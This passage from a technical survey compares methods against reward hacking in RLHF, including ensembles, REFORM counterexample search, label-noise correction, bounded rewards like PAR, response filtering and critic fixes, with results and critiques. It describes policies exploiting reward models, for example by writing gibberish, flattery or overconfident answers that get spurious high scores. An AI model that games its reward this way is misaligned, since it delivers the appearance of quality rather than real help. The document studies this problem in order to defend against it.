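Running five reward models during PPO takes a lot of memory. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to get a single network. If the models differed only in their final layer $W_p$, this network's score would equal the average of their scores. When the earlier layers also differ, the network's score can differ from that average.

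How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average over $k$ models then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

Five models reduce the variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if $\rho = 0.5$. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

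Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share errors. Models trained on the same preference pairs learn from the same imbalances. If lists are more common in the preferred responses, every member can learn to reward lists, and both the average and the lowest score will keep that bias. Ensembles are therefore better suited to errors that differ from model to model, such as an erratic score on unfamiliar text.

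### Adding counterexamples

Shared errors come partly from the data, so other researchers change the data. Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses with scores that are too low and bad responses with scores that are too high. To find the bad ones, they train a policy $\pi^-$ on the preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write poor answers. At each step, the search considers this policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ that maximises

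$$r\big(x, [y_{<t}, v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the text so far, and the second keeps the text fluent. The result should be a poor answer that the reward model scores highly. In one published example, a garbled, misspelled answer to a question about stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the dataset's preferred answer scored 3.38.

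The team runs this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found these pairs especially influential. They keep only the responses that reverse the reward model's ranking, add them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrain the reward model from scratch. For Anthropic's dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. RRM, a competing method that recombines existing responses, used 340,296 pairs.

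The main tests used reward models and policies built on Mistral 7B. The team altered preferred responses by adding padding, capitalising or repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. On average, the REFORM models' rankings were more stable than those of the standard and RRM models, though the REFORM models did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops are too small to distinguish from chance. Retraining from scratch mattered, because fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs cut its accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

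The downstream gains were small. With PPO on BeaverTails, Google's Gemini judged the responses slightly less harmful than those trained with the original reward model. They were about as readable, but slightly less varied in meaning. The PPO runs stopped early, so they show little about whether the repaired reward model could withstand longer optimisation. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

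### Correcting noisy labels

CleanRM corrects for wrong labels in the original data. It applies to feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up (1) or thumbs-down (0). Let $\mu$ be the probability that a response which deserves a 1 receives a 0, and $\nu$ the probability of the opposite error. Both can differ from response to response. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for labels 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

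$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Take a response that deserves a 1, with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$. It receives a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so its average corrected loss is

$$0.8 \cdot \frac{0.9\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0}{0.7} + 0.2 \cdot \frac{0.8\,\ell_0 - 0.1\,\ell_1}{0.7} = \ell_1,$$

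which is the loss for the correct label. The correction becomes unstable for very unreliable labels. If both error rates are 0.45, the denominator is 0.1 and a single label can enter the loss with a weight of 5.5.

Nobody knows the error rates, so Pan and colleagues train a second network to estimate them from a small set of trusted labels. The method uses these rates to estimate the true label behind each noisy one. It then matches the noisy examples to the trusted ones by optimal transport, which pairs up two distributions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two examples is small if the responses have similar hidden states and the estimated label agrees with the trusted one. Training adjusts the estimated error rates to reduce the total mismatch.

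The team took three preference datasets, kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. CleanRM predicted the true labels better than 20 other noise-correction methods on all three datasets. The team then used GRPO to train two policies against reward models built from one of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives safety scores on three benchmarks, where higher is safer. TrainRef is the strongest of the other methods.

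| Policy | Benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

These large gains show that better labels can improve the policy. However, the noise was simulated, and the team reported only safety scores for the policies, so the gains could partly reflect more frequent refusals. The method also assumes that the trusted labels are right, so if the experts who supply them share a bias, the reward model will learn it.

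### When removing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) raises the main objection to this approach. A reward model usually has several biases, and the features behind them tend to occur together. Removing the reward for one feature can therefore change how much the policy uses another.

They study corrections that target a single feature. To measure how much the score relies on each feature, they fit the score as a weighted sum of features on a fixed set of responses, the audit data. If $g_1$ is the weight of length, $\phi_1$, the simplest correction is

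$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_1\,\phi_1(x,y).$$

On the audit data, the corrected score no longer depends linearly on length, and it depends on every other feature as it did before. But the policy trains on its own responses, where the features may be related to each other differently.

To classify the outcome, the team compares the best policy under the corrected score with the best policy under the original one:

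| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A simple case shows how another feature can change. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and that these are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, each with variance 1. Exponential tilting then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of feature $j$ by

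$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, j)}{\beta}.$$

If confident answers tend to be shorter because hedging takes words, this covariance is negative. In that case, the reward for length was lowering the policy's confidence, so removing it makes the policy more confident.

### Why benchmarks on fixed data can't detect this

The same formula is the core of a proof that no benchmark on fixed data can distinguish the outcomes. The team holds the audit data, the reward model, the correction and the true quality fixed, and varies only the starting policy. The table shows their four policies with $\beta = 1$ and a covariance of 0.3, though the proof allows a range of covariances.

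| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any benchmark that uses only the audit data gives the same result in all four cases, because those data are the same in each. This is true of ranking accuracy, win rates and measured reliance on length, even if every response's true quality is known.

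The proof classes a case as harmful substitution even though the other spurious feature, confidence, becomes less common and so hardly substitutes for length. The definition allows this because it counts any change in another spurious feature, in either direction. This flaw in the label doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof would still work if the covariance between length and confidence had the opposite sign, which would make confidence rise.

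The theorem depends on the audit data differing from the starting policy's own responses. If the audit data come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, developers can weight each response by $\exp(r'/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee a good policy, even with a fixed starting point. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. InfoRM's collapse in the CausalRM experiments is another example.

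### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution occurs in training, the team used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward per 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, fell from 56% to 41%.

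The policy's stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage.

The experiment doesn't establish why the policy became more confident. The reward model may score confident answers higher, as the team argues, or shortening the answers may itself have removed both hedges and useful reasoning. The length penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so it may have been too strong.

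The team also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One, a calibration method, reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts on AlpacaEval, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration. For three of them, this correlation with length was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers. AlpacaEval win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. The other correction improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

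### Testing the policy's own outputs

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a repair by examining the responses that policies produce when optimized against the reward model. Developers would apply best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run with the reward model before and after the correction, using at least two unrelated starting policies, and compare the responses' true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They would also report how the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$ but leaves ranking accuracy unchanged.

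The team proves that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the same measurements. The measurements are hard to obtain because, outside tasks with checkable answers, nobody observes true quality directly. The test also can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

The team surveyed 30 published mitigation methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish a clean success. True quality fell in at least one setting with five of the methods. The results for another twelve show that the policy improved but include too little about other spurious features, and the results for the remaining thirteen don't include a measure of the policy's true quality.

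### How defenders of repair reply

Defenders of repair can accept this test, because a correction that raises quality is still an improvement even if it makes the policy somewhat more confident. CausalRM raised the accuracy of the policy's final answers on mathematics, which a change in style cannot do. The theorem shows that the same correction can help one policy and harm another, but not how often either happens. Lamparth and colleagues themselves consider repeated correction unavoidable for qualities that no program can check.

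The defenders' best reply is to retrain the reward model on fresh responses from the policy, so that the audit data reflect its current behavior. If a length penalty has made the policy overconfident, its new responses will contain confident wrong answers, which annotators can compare with better ones. Fresh comparisons are also efficient, because the Bradley–Terry loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

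REFORM is a cheaper approximation that searches for such mistakes before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang generated examples automatically because labelling is expensive, but they note that their method can also use further rounds of human judgements.

Retraining works best against errors that annotators can recognise, such as a high score for an answer that was cut off, but it doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 used feedback from users, which may have favoured flattery. Lamparth and colleagues add that without a test of the policy's outputs, each round of correction can shift a bias that the next round has to correct.

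Retraining also takes time because annotators must first compare the new responses. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on the old scores, and a response scored at 9.0 instead of 1.0 can distort many updates before the next reward model is ready.

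## The view that the reward should be bounded

A limit on the reward takes effect from the first update and needs no new annotations. Supporters accept that the reward model will keep making mistakes and argue that its highest scores are the least trustworthy. Selecting for high scores favors responses with overestimated rewards, and annotators have seldom compared the unusual text that receives such scores. Unlike most repairs, a limit works without identifying the feature that earned the spurious reward. It also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed.

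### Reward as the chance of beating a reference answer

Fu and colleagues call their method Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the starting policy writes $M$ reference responses, which the reward model scores as $r_{\text{ref}}^1, \dots, r_{\text{ref}}^M$. PPO then trains on

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}^m\big)$$

instead of the raw score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to that reference, if the reward model is right. The prompt's arbitrary offset cancels in the subtraction.

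The curve reflects two design principles, that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. At the start of training, the policy's responses are about as good as the references, so most margins are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Its slope is 0.25 there, 0.045 at a margin of 3, and 0.0003 at a margin of 8.

The team used ten references per prompt by default, but a single reference gave similar results. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score with no reference did much worse. Using more references does protect against an error in any one reference's score. If a single reference wrongly scored 9.0, ordinary responses would all get a reward near zero and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. If one of ten references had that score, the differences between ordinary responses would shrink by only 10%.

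### The eight scores under PAR

In the example of eight responses, suppose the reference score is 1.0 and the critic predicts a shaped reward of 0.5. The last two columns show the advantages after batch normalisation, if these eight responses are the whole batch.

| Score | PAR reward | Advantage, raw | Advantage, PAR | Normalised, raw | Normalised, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 (spurious) | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
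| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| 1.0 (three responses) | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.67 |

PAR reduces the outlier's advantage from 8.0 to 0.50 and the best sound response's from 0.2 to 0.05, so their ratio drops from 40 to 10. The ratio matters more than the absolute size because Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalises advantages within each batch. In a batch of eight, normalisation restores the outlier's advantage to almost its old size, but the sound responses are now 0.59 apart instead of 0.15. PAR helps more in a larger batch. With one such outlier among 512 responses, the best sound response has a normalised advantage of 1.32, compared with 0.49 for raw scores and 1.67 with no outlier.

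PAR can't correct the sign of the outlier's advantage. An accurate score for the response would be about 1.0, so its advantage should be about zero, or negative if the response were worse. Any function that rises with the score preserves the order of the responses, so the outlier still gets the largest positive advantage. PAR also leaves small, common biases almost unchanged, because the sigmoid is nearly straight near the reference score. A bonus of 0.3 for bullet points still counts as much as 0.3 points of quality.

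PAR also doesn't remove the policy's long-run incentive to exploit the reward model. Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and a worthless one scores 8 above it, giving PAR rewards of 0.953 and 0.9997. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in the main PAR experiments, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of the worthless answer over the good one by about 12,000. The optimum therefore still favours the worthless answer, although the reward pushes the policy only weakly towards it. Fu and colleagues describe PAR as delaying reward hacking.

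### Results after one epoch of training

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, trained with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ranked roughly 70% of test pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the policies' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate, corrected for length |
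|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | Raw score | 0.10% |
| Clipping | Score limited to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| WARM | Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.67% |
| Min-max | Score rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the score minus reference scores | 70.81% |

Policies with win rates near zero had stopped writing usable answers. One policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and strung together phrases such as "captivating cosmic threads" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

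The table overstates how much PAR improves the best policy a developer could obtain. It compares policies at a fixed point, after the unshaped run had collapsed, and a developer who had stopped that run earlier would have kept a much better policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint and think its main benefit is a longer period in which training can safely be stopped. When they extended training to a second epoch, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell while PAR's stayed high. PAR's advantage over unshaped PPO also depends on the model, since Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse even without shaping.

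The team also compared the reward model's preference scores with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a preference score of about 0.8. This supports bounding the reward, but it also suggests that PAR levels off rather late, because a score of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of only 1.4 points over the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

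### Why clipping to a running mean failed

Clipping bounded the reward, but the win rate still ended at zero. It limits each score to the range from $\mu - s$ to $\mu + s$, where $\mu$ is the running mean and $s$ is the running standard deviation. This should work well against a single outlier. If the running statistics come from the seven sound responses, the upper limit is 1.12, and the outlier's advantage over a critic estimate of 1.0 falls to 0.12, the same as that of the best sound response.

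The likely weakness is that the limit moves with the policy. If the policy learns a habit that adds 0.1 to every score, the running mean eventually rises by 0.1, and so does the upper limit. The next habit then earns a reward too. PAR's references come from the frozen starting policy, so changes in the policy can't raise the limit. Fu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but this account fits their finding that lowering a fixed maximum on the raw reward reduced reward hacking.

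Min-max scaling is harder to explain, because its limits also move, yet it worked for an epoch. Dividing the scores by a range of 20 strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which is like raising the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. In a separate test, raising the coefficient to 0.1 also reduced hacking. PAR reached a similar proxy reward to that run but a higher win rate, so it probably does more than strengthen the KL penalty.

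A fixed ceiling isn't always enough. The team tried a sigmoid that stays flat near the reference score and is steepest 3 points above it. Early win rates were lower, and reward hacking appeared later in training. This curve gives its strongest incentive well beyond the margin of 1.4 where preference scores had become unreliable. Another method, which takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, also failed. It approaches its ceiling much as PAR does but has no lower limit. The position of the steep part and the treatment of very low scores may therefore matter as much as the ceiling.

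### A variance bound of one million

Fu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why PAR made the critic's loss smaller and steadier. For a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, it states that the return has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof assumes that every token's reward lies between −1 and 1. The return then lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a variable confined to an interval of width $d$ has a variance of at most $d^2/4$.

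The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but its bound is too loose to reveal much about these experiments. The team used $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes the bound one million. The raw scores in the eight-response example have a variance of 7.0, so they easily satisfy the bound without PAR. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting in RLHF, the bound is infinite.

If we leave aside the KL penalty, a direct calculation gives a far tighter bound on the variance of the return. The shaped reward arrives only at the last token, so the return lies between 0 and 1 and its variance can't exceed 0.25 at any discount factor.

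A lower critic loss under PAR partly reflects a change of units, so it doesn't show that the critic learns better. In the example, PAR reduces the variance from 7.0 to 0.028, but dividing every raw score by 16 would reduce it by about as much. The outlier's share of the variance hardly changes, falling from 87% to 85%. A fairer comparison would measure the critic's error relative to the variance of the rewards it has to predict.

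### Training on the highest and lowest scores

Another approach leaves the scores alone and limits which responses can affect the policy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, start from a premise that seems to contradict PAR's. They find reward models more reliable at high and low scores than at moderate ones. Their method, PF-PPO, samples $N$ responses to each prompt, ranks them by score and selects some of them for an otherwise ordinary PPO update. They tested three filters:

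- Best-of-N always selects the highest-scoring response.
- Best-random selects the highest-scoring response half the time and one of the others at random half the time.
- Best-worst selects the highest-scoring response half the time and the lowest-scoring one half the time.

The evidence for the premise comes mainly from programming problems, where tests show whether an answer is correct. A policy wrote ten solutions to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark. The team grouped solutions with similar scores, calculated the share of correct solutions in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The share varied little between repetitions at high and low scores.

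Some of that consistency follows from arithmetic. If 95% of the solutions in a group are correct, the standard deviation for a single solution is 0.22, compared with 0.5 in a group where half are correct. A perfectly calibrated reward model would therefore also look steadier at the extremes. Averaging within groups also hides individual errors. In one published example, a program that converts fractions to decimals combined parts of two correct methods into a wrong one and still received a high score.

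To choose a filter before training, the team measures how well a straight line predicts the groups' correctness from their scores, using $R^2$, the share of variation that the line explains. On the starting policy's responses, $R^2$ was 0.886 without a filter, 0.952 with best-worst and 0.454 with best-of-N. A filter that keeps a wider range of scores gets a higher $R^2$ even if the errors are the same size, because there is more variation for the line to explain.

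The team then trained a 6.7-billion-parameter programming model with each filter. The fairest comparison is PPO with several responses per prompt and no filter, because sampling several responses helps even without a filter. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt. MBPP is another set of Python problems, and the LeetCode problems come from programming contests.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
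|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| PPO, several responses | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

The gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0% in the paper's abstract match relative improvements over other baselines. Compared with unfiltered PPO on several responses, the best filter gained 2.7, 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, or four to five problems per benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reported each method's best score across five epochs, which makes small differences less certain. In a later test on a wider range of tasks with a different model, PF-PPO raised logic accuracy by 2.3 points over standard PPO but made no meaningful difference in programming.

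Best-of-N's poor results suggest that PPO needs bad responses for contrast, and contrast may explain much of the benefit of the other two filters. On two sets of primary-school mathematics problems, best-random improved on standard PPO by 2.1 and 2.8 points with a learned reward model, and by 1.7 and 0.4 points when the reward came from checking the final answer. Checking the answer leaves little reward-model error to filter out, so something other than noise reduction must account for the gains in that setting. Because the comparison was with standard PPO, sampling more responses may also have contributed.

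PF-PPO is a poor defence against a large spurious reward. In the eight-response example, best-random and best-worst would each select the 9.0 half the time, compared with one eighth under uniform sampling. Zhang and colleagues' reward model can't produce such an outlier because they define its scores as lying between −1 and 1. This limit also makes their premise easier to reconcile with PAR's. A high score may be reliable on programming problems with a bounded scale, but unreliable in open-ended dialogue after the policy has learned to exploit an unbounded one.

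### Weighting a response by how easily its sign would flip

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

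As before, the score is $W_p^\top h_j$, where $h_j$ is the hidden state of response $j$, and a constant in the score would cancel. With $\bar h$ for the group's average hidden state, the advantage is $A_j = W_p^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. The most damaging change of a given size points directly along or against $h_j - \bar h$, so the smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero has size

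$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error it guards against. A response with $\Delta_j = 4\varepsilon$ keeps 75% of its advantage, and one with $\Delta_j = \varepsilon$ has no effect on the update. When $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the multiplier is negative and reverses the update. Developers choose what fraction of each batch falls below $\varepsilon$.

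To test the method, the team trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. A "gold" model again stood in for human annotators. The table shows how often it preferred the policies' responses to reference responses. Among the competing methods, AdvPO penalises uncertain rewards, BSPO discourages responses unlike those of the starting policy, and UWO penalises disagreement among three reward models.

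| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Best competing method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% (AdvPO) | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% (BSPO) | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% (AdvPO) | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% (AdvPO) | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% (UWO) | 48.6% |
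| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% (AdvPO) | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings and added almost no computing time. But as with PAR, much of its largest gain comes from avoiding a late collapse. On summaries with Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. If both runs had been stopped at their peaks, the difference would have been about 6 points instead of 39.

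The result also depends on choosing the right fraction. With Pythia 1B, the final win rate was 20% when a tenth of the responses fell below $\varepsilon$ and 60% when four tenths did. Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the same gold win rate that they report, which developers wouldn't normally have. But SignCert-PO kept its lead on Pythia 1B when an unrelated model, Gemma-3-27B-it, judged the summaries.

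SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, but at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO improved on Dr.GRPO. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses was nearly as effective as SignCert-PO, and raised Dr.GRPO to 57.6% on the Pythia 1B task. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, though both of these figures come from single runs.

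Most of the benefit seems to come from reducing the influence of responses near the group mean. A simpler version that uses only the size of the advantage, not hidden states, reached 54.3% on the same task. So in practice SignCert-PO, like PF-PPO, gives relatively more weight to extreme scores, while PAR gives them less.

This is a weakness when an extreme score is wrong. Substituting the formula for $A_j$ into $\Delta_j$ gives

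$$\Delta_j = \|W_p\|\,|\cos\psi_j|,$$

where $\psi_j$ is now the angle between $W_p$ and $h_j - \bar h$. The length of $h_j - \bar h$ has cancelled, so a spurious score can grow without limit and look no less reliable, provided that the direction stays the same.

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one response can also shift the group mean and flip the signs of the others, as in the eight-response example. If the other seven responses have nearly identical hidden states, the outlier pulls $\bar h$ away from all of them along one line. All eight then have almost the same $\Delta_j$, so SignCert-PO can't isolate the response that caused the shift. Bounding the scores first would at least limit how far one response can move the mean.

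## The view that the critic amplifies the error

Limiting the reward reduces the error that enters an update. Other researchers think a wrong score does much of its damage afterwards, when PPO trains a critic on it. Fu and colleagues attribute their collapsed runs to extreme rewards that made the critic's predictions inaccurate, which produced advantages that changed the policy too aggressively.

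Changing the policy also changes the critic's target, because the critic has to predict the current policy's return. In the eight-response example, suppose the critic predicts 2.0, and a few aggressive updates raise the share of responses scoring 9.0 from one in eight to one in two, which raises the expected score to about 5.0. Until the critic catches up, the average squared advantage is about 25, compared with 16 for an accurate critic, so the next update is more erratic too.

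On this view, the error starts in the reward model and the critic enlarges it. Since a baseline doesn't change the average direction of an update, the critic can make updates worse only by adding variance or, when $\lambda$ is below 1, by introducing bias through bootstrapping.

### How badly critics predict

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a PPO critic's accuracy on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They cut responses off at several points, had the policy finish each one repeatedly, and used the share of correct answers to estimate the true value at each point. The critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. When the policy wrongly claimed in one response that an equation had only one solution,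 the chance of a correct answer fell by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a related failure, in which the critic's predictions stay comparatively flat within a response while the true value changes sharply. It attributes this partly to the similar gradients of nearby tokens, which make many of the critic's updates redundant. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response reduced the flattening and improved the policy. With flat predictions and $\lambda = 1$, every token in a response gets nearly the same advantage, so the critic adds little beyond what a group average would provide.

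The importance of these errors is less clear. Wang and colleagues built a critic that models changes in value directly, by outputting an increment at each token and summing the increments. With the policy held fixed, this raised directional accuracy only from 50.7% to 52.7%. In full training, however, the new critic raised mathematics scores on two models by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO. Either small improvements in the critic have large effects, or most of the gain came from improvements that directional accuracy doesn't measure.

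### Starting the critic from the reward model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the common practice of starting the critic from the reward model's weights can derail training from the first steps. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. Responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The check was unlikely to favour short responses, so the team examined the advantages and found them systematically higher for earlier tokens.

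The reward model had learned to score only finished responses, and it tended to give unfinished ones lower scores. A critic with the same weights therefore predicts a higher return as a response gets longer. Suppose its prediction rises by 0.02 per token over 100 tokens, from about −1 to 1, and the response then scores exactly 1. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token has an advantage of about 0.4, a token ten places from the end has 0.16, and the last has zero. If 1 is the policy's average score, all these advantages should be near zero.

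Yuan and colleagues' repair has two parts. They first froze the policy and trained the critic on full returns until its loss settled, which stopped the collapse in length. They then set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and to 0.95 or 0.99 for the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
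|---|---|
| PPO, critic started from the reward model | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate $\lambda$ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

The policy did best at $\lambda = 0.99$ and much worse at 1, where accuracy was 29.4%. This conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO's reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$. Critic pretraining or the longer responses may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy gradient at any $\lambda$. However, their derivation removes only the prediction used as a baseline. The critic's later predictions stay in the estimated return, where their errors bias the update.

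In RLHF, such a critic can also inherit the reward model's biases about content, such as overrating flattery. Pretraining can correct the predictions for unfinished text, but it won't remove these biases, because the critic trains on returns that contain them.

Training the critic first has since spread to other tasks. *T1* (2026), which teaches agents to work in a command-line terminal, trains the critic for one epoch before the first policy step. Its comparison with an untrained critic also changes the training tasks, so it can't isolate the benefit of training the critic first.

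### PPO, A2C and GRPO on the same preference data

If the critic amplifies reward errors, a method without a critic should be more stable on the same data. Fu and colleagues trained four models with PPO, GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. A2C is a simpler method that has a critic but doesn't clip the policy's probability ratio. GPT-5-nano compared the policies' answers with those of the supervised starting models on 256 test prompts. The table shows the runs on raw scores.

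| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Reward hacking, with a gradual fall in win rate | Hacking, then collapse to a win rate of 0.40 | Stable, with mild late hacking |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse to a win rate of 0 | Collapse from about 0.5 to 0 | Mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Stable | Win rate falls from about 0.68 to 0.52 |
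| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Stable, with little improvement | Improvement to about 0.84 |

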